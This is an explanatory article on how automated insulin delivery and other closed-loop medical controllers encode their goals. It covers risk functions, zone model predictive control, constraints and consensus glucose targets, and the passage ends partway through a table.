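# How Automated Insulin Dosing and Other Closed-Loop Medical Controllers Define Their Goals

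## How closed-loop therapy works and where its goal is set

A closed-loop medical controller repeatedly measures some state of the body, computes a dose of treatment from the measurement, and delivers it automatically. The best-studied example gives insulin to people with diabetes. Others adjust the oxygen that premature babies breathe, the anesthetic that keeps a patient asleep during surgery, or the electrical pulses that ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Because no clinician reviews each dose, someone has to specify beforehand what the dosing should achieve, in a form that a computer can act on.

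Automated insulin delivery (AID) combines a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), an insulin pump, and a dosing algorithm that automatically adjusts the pump. The CGM is a sensor under the skin that estimates glucose every few minutes. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still doses for meals. *Closed-loop therapy* (Royston, Hovorka and Boughton, 2025) calls hybrid systems the standard of care for type 1 diabetes.

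### Type 1 diabetes and the action of insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin. More than nine million people have the disease (Lakshman, Boughton and Hovorka, 2023, *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery in the management of type 1 diabetes*). Insulin lets muscle and fat take up glucose from the blood and keeps the liver from releasing more. Without it, glucose builds up in the blood while the body burns fat instead, and the liver turns some of that fat into acids. A dangerous build-up of these acids, called diabetic ketoacidosis, can kill. It can develop within hours if a person's insulin pump stops delivering, because the pump holds only fast-acting insulin, which leaves no long-lasting reserve in the body. With a milder shortage, high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years.

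Too much insulin is a more immediate danger than too little. The brain runs mainly on glucose, and a person whose glucose falls too far becomes confused, may have a seizure or lose consciousness, and can die within hours if nobody helps. Doctors call hypoglycemia severe when it impairs someone so much that they need another person's help. At night, the person may be alone, or anyone who could help may be asleep.

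A healthy pancreas releases insulin straight into the blood and can stop within minutes. A pump delivers it under the skin, where it is absorbed slowly. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) reports a peak effect at roughly 90 minutes and some action for up to eight hours. Pausing the pump stops further delivery but cannot remove the insulin already under the skin, which keeps working. Raising glucose quickly requires food or glucagon, a hormone with the opposite effect. The first automated system, which Arnold Kadish built in 1963, had a second pump for raising glucose, but the system was the size of an army backpack and never reached the market. Nearly all of today's systems carry only insulin. They can lower glucose but can only wait for it to rise, which is why Blauw and colleagues do not expect algorithmic safeguards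 to prevent every episode of low glucose.

### One cycle of the controller

Most AID systems run through the same loop every five minutes. CamAPS FX adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes, according to *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*. Manufacturers keep the details of their algorithms private, according to *Automating insulin delivery through pump and continuous glucose monitoring connectivity*. But patients and their families have written and published their own algorithms, whose arithmetic anyone can follow.

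The cycle starts with a sensor reading. The algorithm then estimates the insulin on board, which is insulin already delivered that has not yet acted, and forecasts where glucose is heading. AndroidAPS's *How OpenAPS works* explains the simplest version, from the open-source system OpenAPS. It assumes that the user's programmed basal rate (the slow background trickle of insulin) would hold glucose steady if nothing else were going on. From there:

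eventual glucose = current glucose − (insulin sensitivity × insulin on board)

Insulin sensitivity is how much one unit of insulin lowers a given person's glucose. Suppose the reading is 180 mg/dL, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and 1.5 units are on board. The forecast is 180 − 60 = 120, which is 20 above a target of 100, so the controller should give another half unit. With 2.5 units on board, the same reading gives a forecast of 80, and the controller should cut delivery. The correct dose therefore depends on the insulin on board, which no sensor can measure.

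More complete algorithms forecast a whole curve of future glucose levels. Loop, another open-source system, published by the LoopKit project, adds together four effects: insulin, carbohydrate still being absorbed, the recent trend in readings, and a correction for errors in earlier forecasts. It recalculates the sum at each new reading. The same algorithm now runs in a commercial pump, twiist, and the maker's page, *Loop Algorithm*, describes a forecast of 72 predictions reaching six hours ahead. Commercial systems more commonly look 30 to 60 minutes ahead, according to *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026).

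The controller then calculates the dose. In a worked example from LoopKit's *Algorithm Overview*, the forecast dips to 77 mg/dL and ends at 85, which is 20 below the target of 105, so the calculation reduces the dose. Under a separate rule, Loop commands a basal rate of zero if any point on the forecast falls below a user-set "glucose safety limit", wherever the forecast ends. This rule is a constraint, a limit the controller may not cross whatever the result of the rest of the calculation. Loop sends the command to the pump, the pump reports what it delivered, and Loop includes that amount in its next estimate of insulin on board.

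Commercial controllers fall into three families. Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the effects of possible doses, picks the dose that scores best on a formula (the objective function), and repeats this at the next glucose reading. Proportional-integral-derivative control sets the dose from the current gap between glucose and target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast glucose is changing. Fuzzy logic applies rules modeled on how experienced clinicians reason.

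Every system also needs a fallback for when data stop arriving. After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5 pump system enters a limited mode that gives no more than the pre-programmed basal insulin, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Loop lets its last temporary rate run out, for at most 30 minutes, and then returns to the scheduled rate, as LoopKit's *auto adjust* explains. Blauw and colleagues also recommend capping the insulin that the pump may give in any period, to guard against software and hardware faults.

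Users still have to tell most systems about meals and exercise. Food raises glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it, so the pump has to deliver a meal's insulin at the start, before any sensor could register the food. Galeano and colleagues report that all current systems but one require the user to enter the carbohydrate in a meal; the exception, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, requires only a rough description. Exercise lowers glucose, sometimes for hours afterwards, so the user must announce it well ahead to give insulin delivery time to fall. Users also replace sensors and infusion sets, and get up for alarms.

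Meals make glucose harder to control, as results from the main Omnipod 5 study reflect. Children's glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL for 78.1% of the night but only 68.0% of the whole day. Developers are trying to remove the need for users to announce meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial in 24 adults of MiniMed Vivera, an algorithm that may keep glucose on target without these announcements, though a feasibility study of that size provides only limited evidence.

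### Measures of glucose control

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. It measures the percentage of hemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, that has glucose attached. The American Diabetes Association's goal for adults with type 1 diabetes is an HbA1c below 7%, which corresponds to an average glucose under about 155 mg/dL. Because HbA1c reflects only the average, a person whose glucose stays at 150 mg/dL all day can have the same result as one whose glucose swings between 50 and 250.

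CGM made it possible to measure swings in glucose. Time in range is the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, unless another range is given. Time below range is the share under 70, and doctors count readings under 54 separately because they are more serious. One percentage point is a little over 14 minutes a day. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) reports that adults using an early AID system gained 5 percentage points of time in range, or 1.2 hours a day, and spent 43 fewer minutes a day below 70.

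All of these are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a trial or regulator accepts in place of how patients feel, function or survive. The sensor's reading is a proxy for blood glucose, and the gap between forecast and target is a proxy for a bad dose, but neither is a surrogate endpoint. HbA1c becomes one when a regulator accepts a fall in HbA1c as proof that a treatment works. Accepting a surrogate should require evidence that changing the measure changes health, not just that the two are correlated.

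Researchers use surrogates because the real outcomes are slow or rare. The main Omnipod 5 study followed 240 people for three months. It recorded three cases of severe hypoglycemia, none of which the investigators attributed to the automated dosing, and one of ketoacidosis, probably from a failed infusion site. Those counts are too small to rank two dosing algorithms, but every participant supplied thousands of glucose readings.

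### Five places where someone writes a goal

The first place the goal is set is the patient's mind, where it may never be written down. People want to live long and keep their sight, but they also want to sleep and to stop thinking about diabetes for a while. Lakshman and colleagues found that the benefits users describe include better sleep and "time off" from the demands of the disease, while their complaints include alarms. Patients also typically prefer to keep their glucose a little high rather than near the bottom of the normal range, especially before bed.

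Clinical outcomes are the events that medicine is trying to change, such as death, severe hypoglycemia, ketoacidosis, blindness, and kidney failure. Clinicians and researchers define these outcomes, which omit much of what patients care about, including interrupted sleep.

A trial endpoint is the measure that investigators choose in advance to decide whether a treatment worked, and it can differ between trials of the same controller. Researchers have tested CamAPS HX, which doses insulin without meal announcements, in type 2 diabetes, where the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* summarizes an early trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used the system and their usual treatment for 20 days each. The primary endpoint, time in range, was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% with usual treatment. A larger trial, planned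 for 244 adults and described in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, uses HbA1c at 26 weeks instead. HbA1c reflects average glucose over about three months, so 20 days would have been too short to measure it, and the length of a trial therefore helps determine how success is defined. According to Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a roadmap for fully closed-loop systems published in October 2026 gives patients' own reports of distress and quality of life equal weight with glucose.

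The fourth place where the goal is set is the objective function, the formula engineers write for a controller to minimize or maximize when it chooses a dose. Kovatchev, in *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, describes the problem as "maintenance of strict glycemic control without increasing the risk for hypoglycemia". A clinician can work with that description, but a computer needs a number it doesn't include, for how much high glucose is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of low glucose.

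The last component is the settings and constraints, which are the target, the modes for sleep and exercise, the dose caps and the safety limit. Some systems aim for a single glucose value, others for a zone within which they make no correction. The manufacturer fixes some settings and leaves the rest to the patient and doctor. Tandem's Control-IQ steers toward 112.5–160 mg/dL in normal use, 112.5–120 during sleep and 140–160 during exercise, and users can switch modes but cannot edit the numbers, according to the FDA memorandum that Innolitics reproduces. CamAPS FX, by contrast, accepts a personal target for each of up to 48 blocks of the day.

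### One night under two settings

A hypothetical patient illustrates how the five can differ. She is 41, lives alone, and went for a long run before dinner. She can set her pump's target anywhere from 110 to 150 mg/dL, as on Omnipod 5. Her sensor will give 72 readings between midnight and 6 a.m.

With the target at 110, her glucose falls after the run and stays under 70 for half an hour, with a low of 63. The alarm wakes her at three, she drinks some juice, and she lies awake until five. With the target at 150, a slow-digesting dinner raises her glucose to 190. It stays above 180 for two hours before settling near 155, and she sleeps through the night.

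| Where the goal is written | Target 110 | Target 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's wish | Woken and frightened | Slept |
| Clinical outcome | No event, but a higher risk of a severe low | No event, but a higher average if every night is like this |
| Trial endpoint | 92% in range, 8% below | 67% in range, none below |
| Objective function | Scored by distance from 110 | Scored by distance from 150 |
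| Settings and constraints | All obeyed | All obeyed |

The first night has a much better time in range, but the patient would choose the second. The objective function can't be used to settle this, because changing the target also changed how the nights are scored. The sensor readings may also be wrong if she was lying on her sensor. Blauw and colleagues note that pressure can lower readings for 15 to 30 minutes, mostly at night. In that case her blood glucose may never have been low, yet the pump paused, the alarm rang, and the half hour still counts as time below range.

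Real data show the same trade-off, though it is less pronounced. In a preliminary Omnipod 5 study, adolescents and adults averaged 72.5% time in range with the target at 110 and 63.7% at 150, while median time below 70 was 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively. The exact differences are unreliable because the groups were small and were observed for only about three days at most settings, and the highest time in range, 75.1%, came at a target of 130. The gap between target and result is more informative. With the target at 110, average glucose was 154, since meals, delays and caution in the algorithm can all keep glucose from reaching the target.

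### What different kinds of evidence can show

Comparing one written goal with another takes several methods, because each covers only part of the chain. Mathematical analysis can establish which doses a formula ranks best, but not whether those doses help anyone. Surveys and expert panels show how people weigh low blood glucose against high blood glucose when asked, which may differ from what they do in practice. In a simulator, researchers can deliberately give a controller a bad goal and look for reward hacking (a good score on the written goal with a bad result on the intended one) without endangering anyone, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated body. Patient records cover large numbers of real people, but often omit why doctors and patients chose the doses they did.

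Long-term trials and cohort studies can show whether glucose measures track blindness and kidney failure. Randomized trials of AID can show that a system caused a change, but usually only over months and in a surrogate measure. Trials of oxygen, anesthesia and brain stimulation controllers test whether the difficulty is specific to glucose. Observing users in daily life shows which settings they change and what false information they enter to get the dose they want. Regulators' files record which measures were accepted as proof. Recalls and injury reports reveal failures that no goal covered, but usually without a reliable count of people using the device safely.

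## Mathematical analysis of what insulin controllers minimize

Any objective function for insulin dosing implies a tradeoff between high and low glucose, such as how many minutes at 250 mg/dL are as bad as one minute at 50 mg/dL. The engineer may not have chosen this ratio deliberately, but anyone with the formula can calculate it and ask whether a doctor or patient would accept it.

### Kovatchev's risk function

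The ordinary glucose scale is lopsided. A conference report, *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, gives an example in which the target is 100 mg/dL, so a high reading of 300 is four times as far from the target as a low reading of 50. Squaring those distances would penalize 300 sixteen times as heavily as 50, although 50 is the more urgent problem.

Kovatchev's solution was to stretch the low end of the scale and compress the high end before squaring. With BG as glucose in mg/dL and ln as the natural logarithm:

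f(BG) = 1.509 × [(ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381]

risk(BG) = 10 × f(BG)²

The function f is negative below about 112.5 mg/dL and positive above it. Risk is therefore zero near 112.5 and rises on both sides, reaching about 100 at both 20 and 600 mg/dL. Readings of 70 and 180 have nearly equal risks, 7.8 and 7.7, and readings of 50 and 250 both have risks near 22.5. But risk rises much faster on the low side. A fall from 70 to 60 adds 5.8 points, while a rise from 180 to 190 adds 1.9.

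The formula assumes that 70 and 180 mg/dL carry equal risk. Kovatchev chose the constants so that the two ends of the target range would match, as would the two ends of the whole scale. *Use of flash glucose monitoring for post-bariatric hypoglycaemia diagnosis and management*, a study of low glucose after weight-loss surgery, refitted the function the same way, using a target range of 70 to 140 and the 40 to 500 that its sensor could read. Changing the ranges moves the point of zero risk from 112.5 to about 96 mg/dL.

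Researchers usually average the risk over many readings. For the low blood glucose index (LBGI), they add up the risk of each reading below 112.5 and divide by the number of all readings. The high blood glucose index (HBGI) does the same for readings above 112.5. *Continuous Glucose Monitors and Activity Trackers to Inform Insulin Dosing* points out that a raised LBGI can mean many mild lows, a few serious ones, or a mixture. For example, a day with three readings at 70 and seven at 112.5 has an LBGI of 2.3, and a day with one reading at 50 and nine at 112.5 has an LBGI of 2.25, though most patients would consider those days different.

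According to *Diabetes Technology*, the LBGI typically accounted for 40–55% of the variance in significant hypoglycemia over the following three to six months. That supports the shape of the curve on the low side, but predicting lows well doesn't establish how many highs should count as much as one low. Engineers have nonetheless adopted the whole function as a goal, including as the reward for learned controllers, as in Sarkar (2026), *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*.

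### The Magni function and the price of a low

A second risk function, named after the control engineer Lalo Magni, has the same form with different constants. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* prints it beside Kovatchev's:

risk(BG) = 10 × {3.35506 × [(ln BG)^0.8353 − 3.7932]}²

Its minimum lies near 139 mg/dL, about 26 higher than Kovatchev's.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
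|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50.3 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22.3 |
| 112.5 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 139 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 250 | 22.4 | 15.7 |
| 280 | 29.3 | 22.3 |

Kovatchev's function gives one minute at 50 mg/dL the same total risk as one minute at 250, while Magni's gives it the same total risk as 3.2 minutes at 250. A reading of 70 has the same risk as 180 under Kovatchev's function and the same risk as 280 under Magni's. More surprisingly, Magni's function gives 180 the same risk as 107, a reading most people with type 1 diabetes would be very happy with.

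The value judgment is about who bears which harm, and when. Someone whose pump minimizes the Magni risk will have fewer frightening episodes of low glucose at night but a higher average glucose, which may add to the risk of eye and kidney damage over decades. One can defend the higher minimum on practical grounds, since a pump that carries only insulin cannot raise glucose and a margin above the danger zone is therefore useful. But that argument depends on the limits of the equipment and doesn't show that 139 is healthier than 112.5. A researcher who used the same function to grade patients' health would be confusing a safety margin with a measure of health.

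*Four-Point Preprandial Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose for the Assessment of Glycemic Control* uses two other indices with different ideal readings. The Glycemic Risk Assessment Diabetes Equation has its minimum at 5.0 mmol/L (90 mg/dL), and the M-value takes 6.7 mmol/L (about 120 mg/dL) as ideal. The ideal reading therefore varies by almost 50 mg/dL across four formulas in published use. Algebra cannot determine which is right, which is one reason a later score, the Glycemia Risk Index, takes its weights from clinicians' ratings.

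### One dose under five goals

These differences change doses when the forecast is uncertain. Suppose glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. With a perfect forecast, the correction is (220 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.2 units. Now suppose the forecast is equally likely to be 40 mg/dL too low or too high. After a dose of d units, glucose ends at either 260 − 50d or 180 − 50d.

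The simplest objective function squares the distance from the target, so it penalizes high and low glucose equally. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes a real one, for a program that suggests correction doses two hours after a meal. The function adds the squared distance from 120 mg/dL to ten times the squared dose, and the insulin term is so small that it would change a dose of 2.00 units to 1.99. In the example here, a symmetric squared cost is the average of (150 − 50d)² and (70 − 50d)². It is lowest at 2.2 units, so the forecast error doesn't change the dose from what it would be with a perfect forecast. Half the time, that dose leaves the patient at 70 mg/dL, on the edge of hypoglycemia.

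Next, multiply the squared cost by four whenever glucose ends below 110. At the best dose, the gain from a little more insulin in the high case equals the loss in the low case:

150 − 50d = 4 × (50d − 70)

This gives 50d = 86, or 1.72 units, and the patient ends at 174 or 94. For any weight w on lows:

dose = [110 − 40 × (w − 1)/(w + 1)] ÷ 50

A weight of 16 gives a dose of 1.49 units. However large the weight becomes, the dose never falls below 1.4 units, the dose at which the unlucky outcome is exactly 110.

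Time in range gives no such guidance. Every dose from 1.6 to 2.2 units keeps both outcomes between 70 and 180 and scores 100%. A dose of 1.5 units leads to 185 or 105, and a dose of 2.3 units leads to 145 or 65. Both doses score 50%, although few people would consider 185 and 65 equally bad. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* notes that time in range does not distinguish low excursions from high ones.

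| What the controller optimizes | Best dose (units) | Glucose afterwards (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric squared cost, target 110 | 2.20 | 70 or 150 |
| Kovatchev risk | 1.80 | 90 or 170 |
| Squared cost, lows weighted four times | 1.72 | 94 or 174 |
| Magni risk | 1.31 | 115 or 195 |
| Time in range | Anything from 1.60 to 2.20 | 70–100 or 150–180 |

The Magni dose is smaller than any dose a target of 110 mg/dL could produce, however heavily lows are penalized, because the Magni function is lowest at 139 mg/dL. Changing the target can therefore affect the dose more than raising the penalty does. The Magni dose also leaves the patient above 180 mg/dL half the time, so in a trial with time in range as its endpoint, it would score no better than the 2.3-unit dose, which risks a reading of 65 mg/dL.

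The best dose also depends on the size of the forecast error. With lows weighted four times as heavily as highs, cutting the error from 40 to 20 raises the best dose from 1.72 to 1.96 units. If a manufacturer fits a better sensor and lowers the controller's error setting to match, the controller will give larger doses even though the weights haven't changed.

### Zone MPC, term by term

Controllers in use have more complicated goals than a single squared distance. Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, set out a complete one. Zone MPC is model predictive control with a band of acceptable glucose in place of a single target. This controller forecasts glucose for the next 45 minutes and plans insulin for the next 25, but delivers only the first dose of each plan. It minimizes a cost that is the sum of three parts:

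J₁ = Σ [(glucose below the zone)² + Q × (glucose above the zone)²]

J₂ = Σ D × (rate of rise)²

J₃ = Σ [6500 × (insulin above basal)² + 100 × (insulin below basal)²]

**The zone.** In the standard version, the zone runs from 90 to 120 mg/dL by day and from 100 to 120 at night. A forecast inside it adds nothing to J₁. The designers' reasons for using a zone are mainly technical, rather than a medical judgment that 90 and 120 are equally good. The patent *Velocity-weighting model predictive control of an artificial pancreas for type 1 diabetes* (Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle, 2020) explains that sensors are noisy and bodies differ from the model, and that a zone keeps the controller from reacting to noise. The systematic review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* adds that a zone reduces pump activity and power consumption. If unreliable data justifies a zone, better data should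 make it unnecessary. *Artificial Pancreas* (Incremona, Messori and colleagues, 2017) similarly argues that individual models and improved sensors allow controllers to aim for a target instead of a range. A zone can also change with circumstances, as in a controller by Licini (2026) that adjusts it around exercise.

**Velocity weighting** uses a factor, Q, to reduce the penalty on high glucose that is already falling. In the patented version, Q is 1 while glucose is steady or rising, one half when it is falling by 0.5 mg/dL per minute, and nearly zero when it is falling by 1 mg/dL per minute or more. Because insulin acts with a delay, a controller without this weighting would keep adding insulin when glucose was 220 mg/dL and falling, and much of that insulin would act after glucose had returned to normal. Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle tested the change on 111 simulated patients who ate a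 90-gram meal without announcing it. On a grid that grades each patient by their highest and lowest glucose, the share in the worst zone fell from 8% to 2%. Peak glucose was the same, since the weighting applies only while glucose is falling, and some patients took longer to return to the target zone. The published simulations had no sensor noise, which makes any method that depends on the rate of change look better.

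J₂ penalizes any forecast rise in glucose, with extra weight D while glucose is between 140 and 180. The controller therefore starts to respond to a meal before glucose is far above the zone.

**Asymmetric insulin penalties.** In J₃, giving an extra 0.1 unit in one five-minute step carries a penalty of 65, as much as one forecast point about 8 mg/dL outside the zone. Withholding 0.1 unit carries a penalty of 1. The controller can therefore cut insulin with little penalty, but it adds insulin only when it forecasts a substantial high. Most of this controller's caution about hypoglycemia comes from these two weights. In J₁, glucose below the zone has a weight of 1, the same as steady high glucose in the patented version.

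**The insulin-on-board constraint.** Whatever the three costs favor, the controller may not exceed a limit:

most insulin allowed above basal = (glucose − reference) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board

The correction factor is another name for insulin sensitivity. At 220 mg/dL, with a reference of 110 and a correction factor of 50, the body needs 2.2 units. If 1.5 units are already on board, the controller may add at most 0.7. If 2.5 are on board, the rule limits the controller to basal insulin but never forces it below basal.

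The estimate of insulin on board also contains a judgment. In the patent, the assumed duration of the controller's own earlier doses depends on current glucose: two hours above 300 mg/dL, four hours between 200 and 300, six between 140 and 200, and eight otherwise. A shorter duration makes the calculation count less of the earlier insulin, which permits a larger dose when high glucose is the greater concern. It does not reflect insulin wearing off faster at high glucose.

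Ozaslan and colleagues then changed the goal for pregnancy, when guidelines recommend keeping glucose between 63 and 140 mg/dL. They tested three versions of the controller on ten simulated patients in 13 scenarios. The standard version kept glucose in the pregnancy range for an average of 70.6% of the time. Lowering only the zone and the reference value gives an average of 76.5% across the published scenarios. The full redesign reached 80.8%. It also gave larger meal and correction doses, penalized rising glucose earlier, and used a three-hour curve instead of a four-hour one for insulin from meal doses. Over a third of the improvement came from these additional settings, which users would not recognize as targets. With the tighter goal, time below 63 mg/dL rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the scenario most prone to lows.

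The designers adjusted the settings by hand, guided by clinical knowledge, until the simulated results satisfied the consensus limits on time in, above and below range. They left the weights of 6500 and 100 unchanged to keep the search manageable. They therefore chose the objective function to give acceptable results on the measures that a trial would report, rather than deriving it from estimates of harm.

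### Whether caution belongs on glucose or on insulin

Designers disagree about whether to apply an asymmetric penalty to insulin or to predicted glucose. Some penalize extra insulin more than withheld insulin, as in J₃. Others penalize predicted low glucose more than predicted high glucose, as *Overnight glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes* (2018) does.

Putting it on glucose has the advantage of stating the clinical concern directly. Insulin is not harmful in itself, and a patient at 400 mg/dL needs plenty of it. The dose example shows what is at stake. Suppose the controller ignores forecast error and instead adds a penalty of 700 × dose² to the symmetric squared cost. At 220 mg/dL it gives 1.72 units, the same as weighting lows four times. At other readings the two rules part company:

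| Glucose now (mg/dL) | Dose with no caution | Lows weighted four times | Penalty on insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 220 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 400 | 5.80 | 5.32 | 4.53 |

Weighting lows takes a fixed 0.48 units off the dose, or cancels the dose if it was smaller than that. The penalty on insulin takes off a fixed 22%. The penalty therefore withholds the most insulin when a low is least likely, yet still allows a dose at 130 mg/dL, where an error of 40 could bring the patient close to 70. A real controller recalculates every five minutes and makes up some of the missing insulin, which narrows the difference between the two methods but doesn't reverse it.

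The argument for penalizing insulin is that the penalty works even when the forecast misses the low that the dose will cause. Weighting lows changed the dose in the example only because the calculation included the chance of a forecast error. A controller that relies on a single best forecast gives 2.2 units whatever the weight, because that forecast contains no low to penalize. A forecast can also miss a low because its horizon is too short. Insulin peaks at roughly 90 minutes, so a 45-minute forecast ends before most of the danger from the present dose.

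*Simultaneous Model Predictive Control and Moving Horizon Estimation for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Copp, Gondhalekar and Hespanha, 2016) compared the two approaches directly. Gondhalekar is also an inventor on the velocity-weighting patent, so the disagreement is among researchers who have worked together. The paper's new controller weighted lows about 16 times as heavily as highs. The comparison controller weighted glucose above 140 mg/dL and below 80 mg/dL equally, and it weighted insulin above basal at 7000 and insulin below basal at 100. The paper tested each controller in 110 simulations on ten virtual patients who ate three unannounced 90-gram meals. It removed the usual safety limits so that the objective functions would determine the result.

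With the asymmetry on glucose, half as many simulations fell below 60 mg/dL, and the pump never stopped for more than an hour. Insulin delivery rose above basal 20 minutes after a meal instead of 30, but average glucose was slightly higher and time in the desired range was lower. On the grid that grades each simulation by its highest and lowest glucose, 6 simulations landed in the worst zone, against 12 for the comparison controller, and 7 landed in the second-worst zone, against 2, so the totals for the two zones were almost the same, at 13 and 14.

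The experiment does not isolate the effect of the asymmetry, because the new controller also estimated the body's state differently and planned for worst-case disturbances. Copp and colleagues credit the estimator for the faster response to meals. A fair test would change only the asymmetry. Until someone runs one, the argument from the forecast horizon seems the better guide. By that argument, the caution belongs on glucose if the forecast reaches far enough to include the low, and on insulin otherwise.

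A recent design fits that advice. The controller in *Artificial pancreas under stable pulsatile Model Predictive Control* (Licini, Sonzogni and colleagues, 2026) forecasts six hours ahead and applies the asymmetry to glucose, with a weight of 100 on lows and 1 on highs along the forecast. A separate term governs where glucose settles, with weights of a billion and a million respectively. The same weights did not suit all ten virtual patients, because one was so sensitive to insulin that the researchers raised the weight on lows from 100 to 1,000.

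### Penalties and hard constraints

A large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh a finite penalty on a bad outcome, but no benefit can outweigh a constraint that forbids it. In the dose example, forbidding any outcome below 70 caps the dose at 2.2 units, and the objective function determines the dose within that limit.

Whether this is safer depends on what the designer constrains. The controller commands the pump, so it can respect a limit on insulin, barring a fault, but it cannot guarantee a limit on glucose. If a patient is already at 50 mg/dL, no dose of insulin satisfies a rule that glucose must stay above 54, and the optimization has no solution. *Gain Scheduling Model* therefore combines hard limits on insulin with soft limits on glucose, which the controller may break for a penalty that is larger for lows. For people who inject insulin, *Reduced hypoglycemia risk in insulin bolus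 therapy* replaces the glucose constraints with an asymmetric penalty, on the grounds that models of diabetes are too imprecise to enforce them.

Licini, Sonzogni and colleagues use both a target zone and hard limits. Glucose may leave the target zone of 90 to 120 mg/dL for a time, but at every step the forecast must stay between 54 and 300 mg/dL and respect a cap on insulin on board. In 14-day simulations, the virtual patients still spent time below 54 mg/dL because their glucose did not follow the forecast exactly. The median was 0.1% of the time when the controller had information about exercise in advance, and 1.2% when it received that information only as exercise began.

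One remedy is to leave a margin that grows with uncertainty. Licini, Santos and colleagues (2026) tighten the constraints as the controller's estimate of the patient's state becomes less certain. In the dose example, a floor of 70 allows up to 2.2 units when the forecast may err by 40, but only 1.4 units when it may err by 80. If the forecast may err by 150 or more, the floor rules out any insulin for a glucose of 220. To allow a dose in that case, the designer would have to decide how unlikely a low must be before the controller may ignore it. Choosing the margin this way brings back the exchange rate that the constraint was supposed to avoid.

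### Targets in marketed systems

Some marketed controllers use proportional-integral-derivative control, which has no explicit objective function. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* calls this approach transparent but purely reactive, because it responds only after glucose has moved away from the target. The exchange rate is implicit in the settings that turn glucose errors into doses and in the limits on the dose.

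The target is what users and doctors can see. Two of the entries below come from FDA clearance documents that the consultancy Innolitics republishes: *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026) for Tandem's system and Innolitics (2025) for the Omnipod 5 algorithm.

| System | Target (mg/dL) | What the user can change | Automatic limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+ | 112.5–160; sleep 112.5–120; exercise 140–160 | The mode, but not the numbers | Can suspend basal insulin on current or predicted glucose |
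| Omnipod 5 | One value from 100 to 150 | The target | Can pause insulin; gives no more than programmed basal insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data |
| Loop | Set by the user; 105 in LoopKit's example | The target and the glucose safety limit | Zero basal insulin if any forecast point is below the safety limit |

Every Control-IQ+ range except the exercise range starts at 112.5, where Kovatchev's risk function is zero. Omnipod 5's lowest target was 110 until December 2025, when the FDA cleared a target of 100. The supporting study compared simulated results at 100 with real-world results at 110.

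Manufacturers publish a controller's target but keep its weights private, so its goal is only partly known. In the dose example, controllers with the same target of 110 give 2.20, 1.72 or 1.49 units, depending on whether the weight on lows is 1, 4 or 16. Two pumps set to the same target may therefore have noticeably different goals.

People can also change the goal without changing the target. In April 2026 the FDA cleared Control-IQ+ for use in pregnancy, although it has no pregnancy-specific design and its lowest range is well above the 80–110 that Ozaslan and colleagues chose. In the supporting trial, women kept the pump in sleep mode for most of the day and night, which held the target at 112.5–120. Their basal rates, carbohydrate ratios and correction factors were also adjusted, generally to more aggressive values as pregnancy advanced. Tandem's formula is private, but the zone-MPC constraint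 shows how such a change can work. Entering a correction factor of 40 instead of 50 raises the calculated insulin requirement at 220 mg/dL from 2.2 units to 2.75, with the target unchanged.

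## Surveys and expert panels on how to weigh low against high glucose

How much high glucose is worth accepting to avoid a minute of low glucose depends on how bad each outcome is for the people who live with it. Experiments cannot settle this tradeoff, though they can measure how often a pattern of glucose leads to seizures or damaged eyes. Even those measurements are incomplete, because no ethics committee would let researchers hold patients at 50 mg/dL for months to count the injuries. Designers therefore rely on judgment, mostly from expert panels and clinicians and only occasionally from patients.

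### The consensus ranges of 2017 and 2019

Before 2017, researchers reported time in range in too many ways for studies to be compared, according to *Time in range*. In February 2017, the ATTD Congress, a diabetes technology conference, convened a panel of physicians, researchers and people with diabetes to agree on common measures. *International Consensus on Use of Continuous Glucose Monitoring* (Danne, Nimri and colleagues, 2017) set 70–180 mg/dL as the default range and 70–140 as a secondary one. It divided low readings into level 1 (54–69), which should be monitored, and level 2 (under 54), which requires immediate action. It advised researchers to give level 2 more weight but did not specify how much more. Some of the cutoffs had little justification. For example, the panel defined a prolonged low as two hours under 54 and called that measure "somewhat arbitrary".

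A second panel met in 2019 to decide how much time people should spend in each range. Subgroups reviewed the literature and made proposals, and the full panel voted on them. Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, published the results:

| Group | In range | Below range | Above range |
|---|---|---|---|
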